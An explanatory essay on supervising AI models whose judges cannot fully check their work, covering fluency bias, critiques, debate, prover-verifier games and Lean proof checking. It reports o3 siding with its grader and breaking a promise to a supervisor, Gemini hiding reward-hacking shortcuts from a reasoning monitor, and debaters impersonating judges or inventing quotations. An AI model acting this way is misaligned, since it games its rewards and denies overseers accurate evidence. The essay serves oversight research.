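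One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants comprehensions}) - R(\text{grader wants loops})$$

where $R$ is the share of programs in which each copy used comprehensions. If the first copy used them in 80 per cent of programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap. The documents had to set the two against each other because a model that learned only the grader's taste might assume that users shared it.

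The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports results for three such choices of style, averaged over 14 coding tests. Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than early ones did, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the gap between them changed much less during training. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

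Højmark and colleagues then tested a higher-stakes choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

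The late version broke its promise about as often before it learned from any of these documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described leadership as wanting the task finished.

Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that later versions absorb or remember the documents better, and found none sufficient. The gaps that didn't involve the grader changed little, which also counts against better absorption or memory. To check their method, they applied it to a model that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on its tasks. On list comprehensions, that model's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

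The style results are the most relevant to fluency bias because loops and quotation marks are surface features, and the models changed them to suit the grader even when they had learned that users wanted the opposite. A model that believed its judge liked headings and a confident tone might supply both. However, the grader in the documents was an automatic scorer of code, and the researchers supplied the models' beliefs about it, so the experiment doesn't show that o3 had discovered the biases of any real judge. Højmark and colleagues warn, based on these results, that a model with an imperfect grader may pursue what looks correct, but they didn't measure whether siding with the grader led to more wrong answers. The models they tested were also not the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

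If models adapt in this way, the best-of-four calculation is too optimistic. It assumes that polish is unrelated to correctness, but a model that had learned its judge's preferences could add the most polish where it was least confident of the answer. Testers could check for this by comparing the style of a model's answers to questions it usually gets right and questions it usually gets wrong.

### Training on written reasoning

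Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, often with another model's help, to find behaviour that the answer alone wouldn't reveal, such as reward hacking. A model that reward hacks takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by not mentioning the shortcut.

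Google estimated the effect of training on written reasoning by analysing a small existing run that wasn't part of any production model. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the analysis in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

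The 61 per cent fall is in words, and the number of shortcuts the model openly discussed probably fell much less. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that this number rose by 26 per cent, as the signs of hacking did. The shortcuts it didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by the vocabulary of the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

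Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run. The quoted passage does not include the same comparison for the shortcuts themselves. They may have become more common for another reason, since models often find more shortcuts as training continues.

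The model left out evidence that the judge needed, rather than persuading it with better prose, so this failure differs from fluency bias. The judge in the reading experiment also lacked evidence, because the stories were missing. A judge with no preference for polished prose would have been just as vulnerable. But at the end of the run, the model's reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so a monitor that read the reasoning could have caught many of them. A monitor that also checked the solutions might have caught the rest.

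## Supervising models that their judges cannot fully check

Developers need scalable oversight most for work that a supervisor couldn't do alone, such as a long proof or a change to a large program. On such work, a judge's own checks provide little evidence of whether the content is correct, so style can affect the verdict more than content does, even if the judge gives both the right weight.

Suppose again that 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones read well, so good writing doubles the odds that an answer is right. On an easy question, 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones pass the judge's checks, so a pass multiplies the odds by nine. On a hard question, 90 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones might pass, so a pass multiplies the odds by 1.5. Good writing is then stronger evidence than a pass, but it stops being evidence once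 the supervised model learns to write wrong answers as well as right ones.

The main proposals for helping such a judge are AI-written critiques, debates between models, and training models to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify. Each changes what the judge reads, and the new text can mislead it too. For the £96 answer to the coat question, a critic could write that £96 less 20 per cent is £76.80, which gives the judge one sum to check. If the critic instead wrote that the reasoning is superficial and the conclusion doesn't follow, the judge could only decide whether that sounded right, because the same criticism would fit any answer.

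### Critiques written by AI

In the basic procedure, one model answers a question, another looks for mistakes in the answer, and the judge reads both before giving a verdict. Saunders and colleagues showed in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues showed the same for code in 2024. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, who recount this history in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), add that the critics sometimes invented problems, and that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

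Their own experiment used five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and, in a separate role, criticised it. The weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the stronger model argued for its answer and there was no critic.

The table gives the gain from adding a critic, in points of macro-F1. Macro-F1 averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that passes every answer scores badly. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself, among the reviewed cases where its verdict was correct.

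| Critic and judge | Task | Gain | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the last two rows could be due to chance. The large Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that benefited, the false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the judges rejected about as many correct answers as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Letting the two sides rebut each other changed few verdicts and didn't improve accuracy.

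A critique can also stop a judge from doing its own checking. After receiving one, gpt-oss-20B mostly summarised the two positions instead of working through the program. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's objections as claims to verify. Both conditions held in the three successful critic-judge pairs and neither did in the other two, so the experiment can't show how much each matters.

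In the successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's, so a developer could have got almost the same labels by letting the critic decide. The weaker judge is worth keeping only if it can reject a critic that is mistaken or dishonest, and these critics had no incentive to mislead it.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that, in a feasibility study, a detailed AI critique covered a lot of evidence but also affected which issues the human supervisors attended to. In Biswas and colleagues' survey on the AAAI-26 pilot, respondents said that the AI reviews had caught technical mistakes that human reviewers overlooked, and that some had misread the papers. A supervisor who checks only the problems an AI critic lists will catch its false alarms but miss any problems it left out.

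### Debate between models

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute, which would make honesty the winning strategy. In their experiment, a judge that could see little of each image classified the images more accurately when debaters revealed information about them.

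In later experiments, debate helped most clearly when the debaters could quote a passage that the judge couldn't read. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Debate is therefore better established as a way to give a judge evidence than as a way to help it check an argument it already has.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three short turns each. People chose the right claim 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. When a single adviser argued for one claim and answered questions, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

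These results are weaker than they look. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. Guessing would produce 46 right answers on average, and chance could easily produce 53. The adviser also had to argue for the false claim in half the sessions, so people who believed everything it said would have been right half the time. A fairer comparison would let the adviser choose its answer, as Elasky and colleagues did.

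Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be chance. Evidence is mixed on whether the correct side has an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) supports the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but its debates were about subjective questions. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar AI judges deliberate, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

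### Whether style can win a debate

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this on people. They had models write 68 debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a manipulative technique: jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or information placed early to anchor the reader's judgement. The side accusing the culprit used it in half of these debates, and the other side used it in the rest. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and could earn a bonus for naming the culprit.

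The techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2), even though the opponent had a chance to reply. The separate estimates were 11.1 points for length and 7.2 for jargon, but neither was clearly different from zero.

Only part of this is fluency bias, because the longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason and a fallacy is a fault in the argument rather than its presentation. The researchers also kept only the manipulated debates that moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it, so the rhetoric in ordinary debates may be less effective.

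Participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. But the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier. Either way, the two figures average 52 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing. Whatever effect rhetoric had, these debates didn't give people a reliable way to find the culprit.

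Participants who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. Perhaps attending to physical evidence helped, or perhaps people who had already worked out the answer were more likely to cite it. Telling a random half of judges to list the physical evidence before reaching a verdict would show whether attending to it helps.

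### Training the debaters

A debater trained to win is a harder test for a judge than a debater following a prompt. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran this harder test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

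When the judge read only the solution, the solver learned to exploit the judge. Accuracy peaked and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In the debate version, the same model also trained as a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution after reading the critique. The solver's reward was $r$, the share of votes for the solution, and the critic's was $1 - r$. The judge stayed reliable for much longer under this scheme. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 when the model trained on the true answers. The two-point gain is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more in practice because developers without an answer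 key can't tell when to stop training.

The debate worked only when the length of the critiques was limited. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also keep a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Even a critic told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them, because attacking was rewarded more.

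The critiques varied with the judge. With the ordinary judge, the critic often pointed to steps that the solver had in fact skipped. With a weakened judge, which had no private reasoning and fewer than fifty words for its reply, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Giving the solver a rebuttal recovered much of the lost accuracy, although the rebuttal used bold type, capitals and accusations of its own. A judge that can check steps rewards critics for finding real gaps. Scalable oversight has to solve a problem closer to the second case, in which the judge can't check the steps and has two persuasive texts to weigh instead of one.

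### Persuading people is not the same as deceiving them

If people are the final judges, how easily AI can persuade them matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when these experts chose their own issues, did research in advance and could win £1,000. In the last of the four experiments, AI was about three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children.

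Someone who changes their view of a policy or donates to a charity hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Opinions have no answer key, so these experiments can't measure a false acceptance rate. Evidence about factual error has to come from tasks with known answers, such as the detective stories or the task in which crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's advantage to the amount of information it could supply quickly. When they held the AI to human speed and message lengths, coached experts matched it. More information is a good reason to change one's mind if it is true, but a judge with ten minutes can check only a few claims, so a model that supplies forty could win with claims the judge never checked. Researchers could test this by attaching either five or forty supporting claims to right and wrong answers, then comparing how many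 wrong answers people accept.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Developers can train the model to write its solution in a form that a weaker checker can assess, instead of adding a second text. Anil and colleagues introduced this training method, called a prover–verifier game, in 2021 for yes-or-no questions, and Kirchner and colleagues applied it to school mathematics in 2024.

A verifier reads a problem $x$ and a solution $z$ and gives a score $v(x, z)$ between 0 and 1. Ideally it would meet two conditions:

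- *Completeness*: if the prover's solution has the right answer, $v(x, z) = 1$.
- *Soundness*: if a solution has the wrong answer, $v(x, z) = 0$, whoever wrote it and however it reads.

A verifier that met the soundness condition would not accept a wrong answer, however polished, so any fluency bias it had would not matter. To get closer to this condition, developers train a helpful prover to convince the verifier of right answers and a "sneaky" prover to convince it of wrong ones. They then train the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeat the cycle.

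The method has reduced accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues' model solved 60 per cent of the problems, while one trained only to be correct solved 80 per cent. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by training a solver only for correctness and using a separate translator to rewrite each solution for the verifier while keeping its answer. The solver alone got 57.0 per cent of test problems right, and the combination got 56.9 per cent. A prover trained in the ordinary way got 22.3 per cent.

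The 56.9 per cent shows that the translator copied the solver's answers faithfully, as its reward required, but not that the translations are easier to check, for which the evidence is weaker. In the second round of training, the sneaky translator needed more steps to find arguments that fooled the verifier, which suggests that the verifier had improved. Kim and Lee also observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but a judge with a fluency bias might reward those surface qualities just as much in a wrong solution.

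Kim and Lee ran no test with human readers, and their models were small and old (Llama 2 7B wrote the solutions). The method also needs known answers during training, and it counts any solution with the right final answer as correct, even when the reasoning is faulty. It is promising mainly because the verifier trains on wrong solutions designed to fool it. But the verifier learns to reject only the kinds of wrong solution that the sneaky prover produces, and a more capable model could produce others.

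### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics has a checker that is much closer to being sound. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and the manuscripts solve or make progress on 372 of them. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, the Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

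OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Three withdrawals in a day are little evidence of how many errors the collection contains. But a wrong sign is a good example of an error that style can't reveal, since the sentences around it can be as clear and confident as those in a correct paper.

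A proof in Lean, the most widely used system of this kind, is a program. A small component called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If a step works only with a plus sign and the proof has a minus, the kernel rejects the proof. Subramanian's notes on a lecture, *Lean* (2026), describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel applies the same checks whether a person or a model wrote the proof. Other people can also export the proof and check it independently, as de Moura, Lean's chief architect, points out in *Lean* (2026).

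The formal statement can still be wrong. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The mathematician writes that for every number $n$, there are primes $p$ and $q$ greater than $n$ with $0 \le q - p \le 2$. Since $p$ and $q$ can be the same prime, this means only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved. The kernel would therefore accept a very short proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, from the Italian site noze, calls the result of such a mistake "a theorem that is true and off target".

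Readers also have to look for gaps in what the kernel checked. A proof can contain the word "sorry", which marks a step as unproved and lets later steps rely on it, or it can assume an extra axiom. A program can quickly search for both. The noze article found neither in the main files for ten results that OpenAI released in August.

A proof checker such as Lean can verify that a result is correct, but not that it is important or that the paper follows good scholarly practice, such as crediting earlier work. Experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct over the August results, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

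Formal proof greatly reduces what a human judge has to read. A proof may run to thousands of lines, but the judge needs to read only its statement, which may take a few lines, and the definitions it uses. Fluency can still mislead the judge, for instance if a model adds a plausible English summary that doesn't match the formal statement. For the roughly 400 manuscripts without proof code, readers still have to follow the argument. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

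Most work that people want to supervise cannot be fully specified in formal terms. Nobody can write in Lean that a business plan is sound or that a medical summary leaves out nothing important. But a program can often check parts of this work, such as calculations, quotations and references.

### How much authority to give a judge

A judge can have very different amounts of authority. It may only suggest problems to a person, decide which work a person reads, approve work alone, or supply the rewards that train another model. The right level depends on how much wrong work it would let through. If $\theta$ is the share of the work that is right, $T$ the share of right work that the judge passes and $F$ its false acceptance rate, then the share of accepted work that is wrong is

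$$\frac{(1-\theta)F}{\theta T + (1-\theta)F}$$

Suppose a judge passes 95 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. If the supervised model is right 90 per cent of the time, 3.4 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong. On harder questions, where the model is right half the time, 24 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong, even if the judge is just as good at spotting errors. The judge is probably worse at spotting them on harder questions. A developer should therefore decide how much authority to give the judge separately for each kind of task and level of difficulty.

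1. Measure false acceptance on hard items. Choose tasks at the difficult end of what the judge will handle, with answers that experts or a program have established, and include wrong answers that are well written. The number of wrong items limits what a good result can prove. If a judge rejects all 100, its true false acceptance rate could still be about 3 per cent, and if it rejects all 20, about 14 per cent.

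2. Compare the judge with doing nothing. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found no overall advantage from simple oversight protocols for people who knew that a model was usually right. They recommend testing whether a protocol beats plain deference to the model. If the judge relies on a critic, also test whether the critic detects more errors than the judge does alone, and read some of the judge's responses to see whether it checks the objections.

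3. Plant new errors in real work, without telling the judge or the people who use its verdicts. Include omissions and mistakes that span distant parts of a document, since reviewers of every kind tend to miss these. Don't reuse old errors, because a later model may have trained on them.

4. Have somebody independent check a random sample of the verdicts, including the work that the judge accepted with confidence. The checkers should use tests, sources or their own derivation, and shouldn't know the judge's verdict until they have finished.

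5. Set the level of authority by the cost of a missed error. A judge with a false acceptance rate of 30 per cent can still be useful for suggesting problems to a reviewer who reads everything anyway. It shouldn't approve security repairs alone. Training another model on its verdicts needs stricter evidence than grading does, because training searches for whatever the judge gets wrong.

6. Repeat the tests whenever the supervised model, the judge or the prompt changes, and at intervals during training. Suppose the supervised model improves from 90 to 98 per cent right, but its remaining errors are so subtle that the judge now accepts 90 per cent of them. The share of accepted work that is wrong falls from 3.4 to 1.9 per cent, so the random sample looks better than before, although the judge has almost stopped catching errors. Fresh planted errors as subtle as the model's own would reveal the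 decline. The developer should then reduce the judge's authority until a better check is available, even if the model's work has never looked more reliable.
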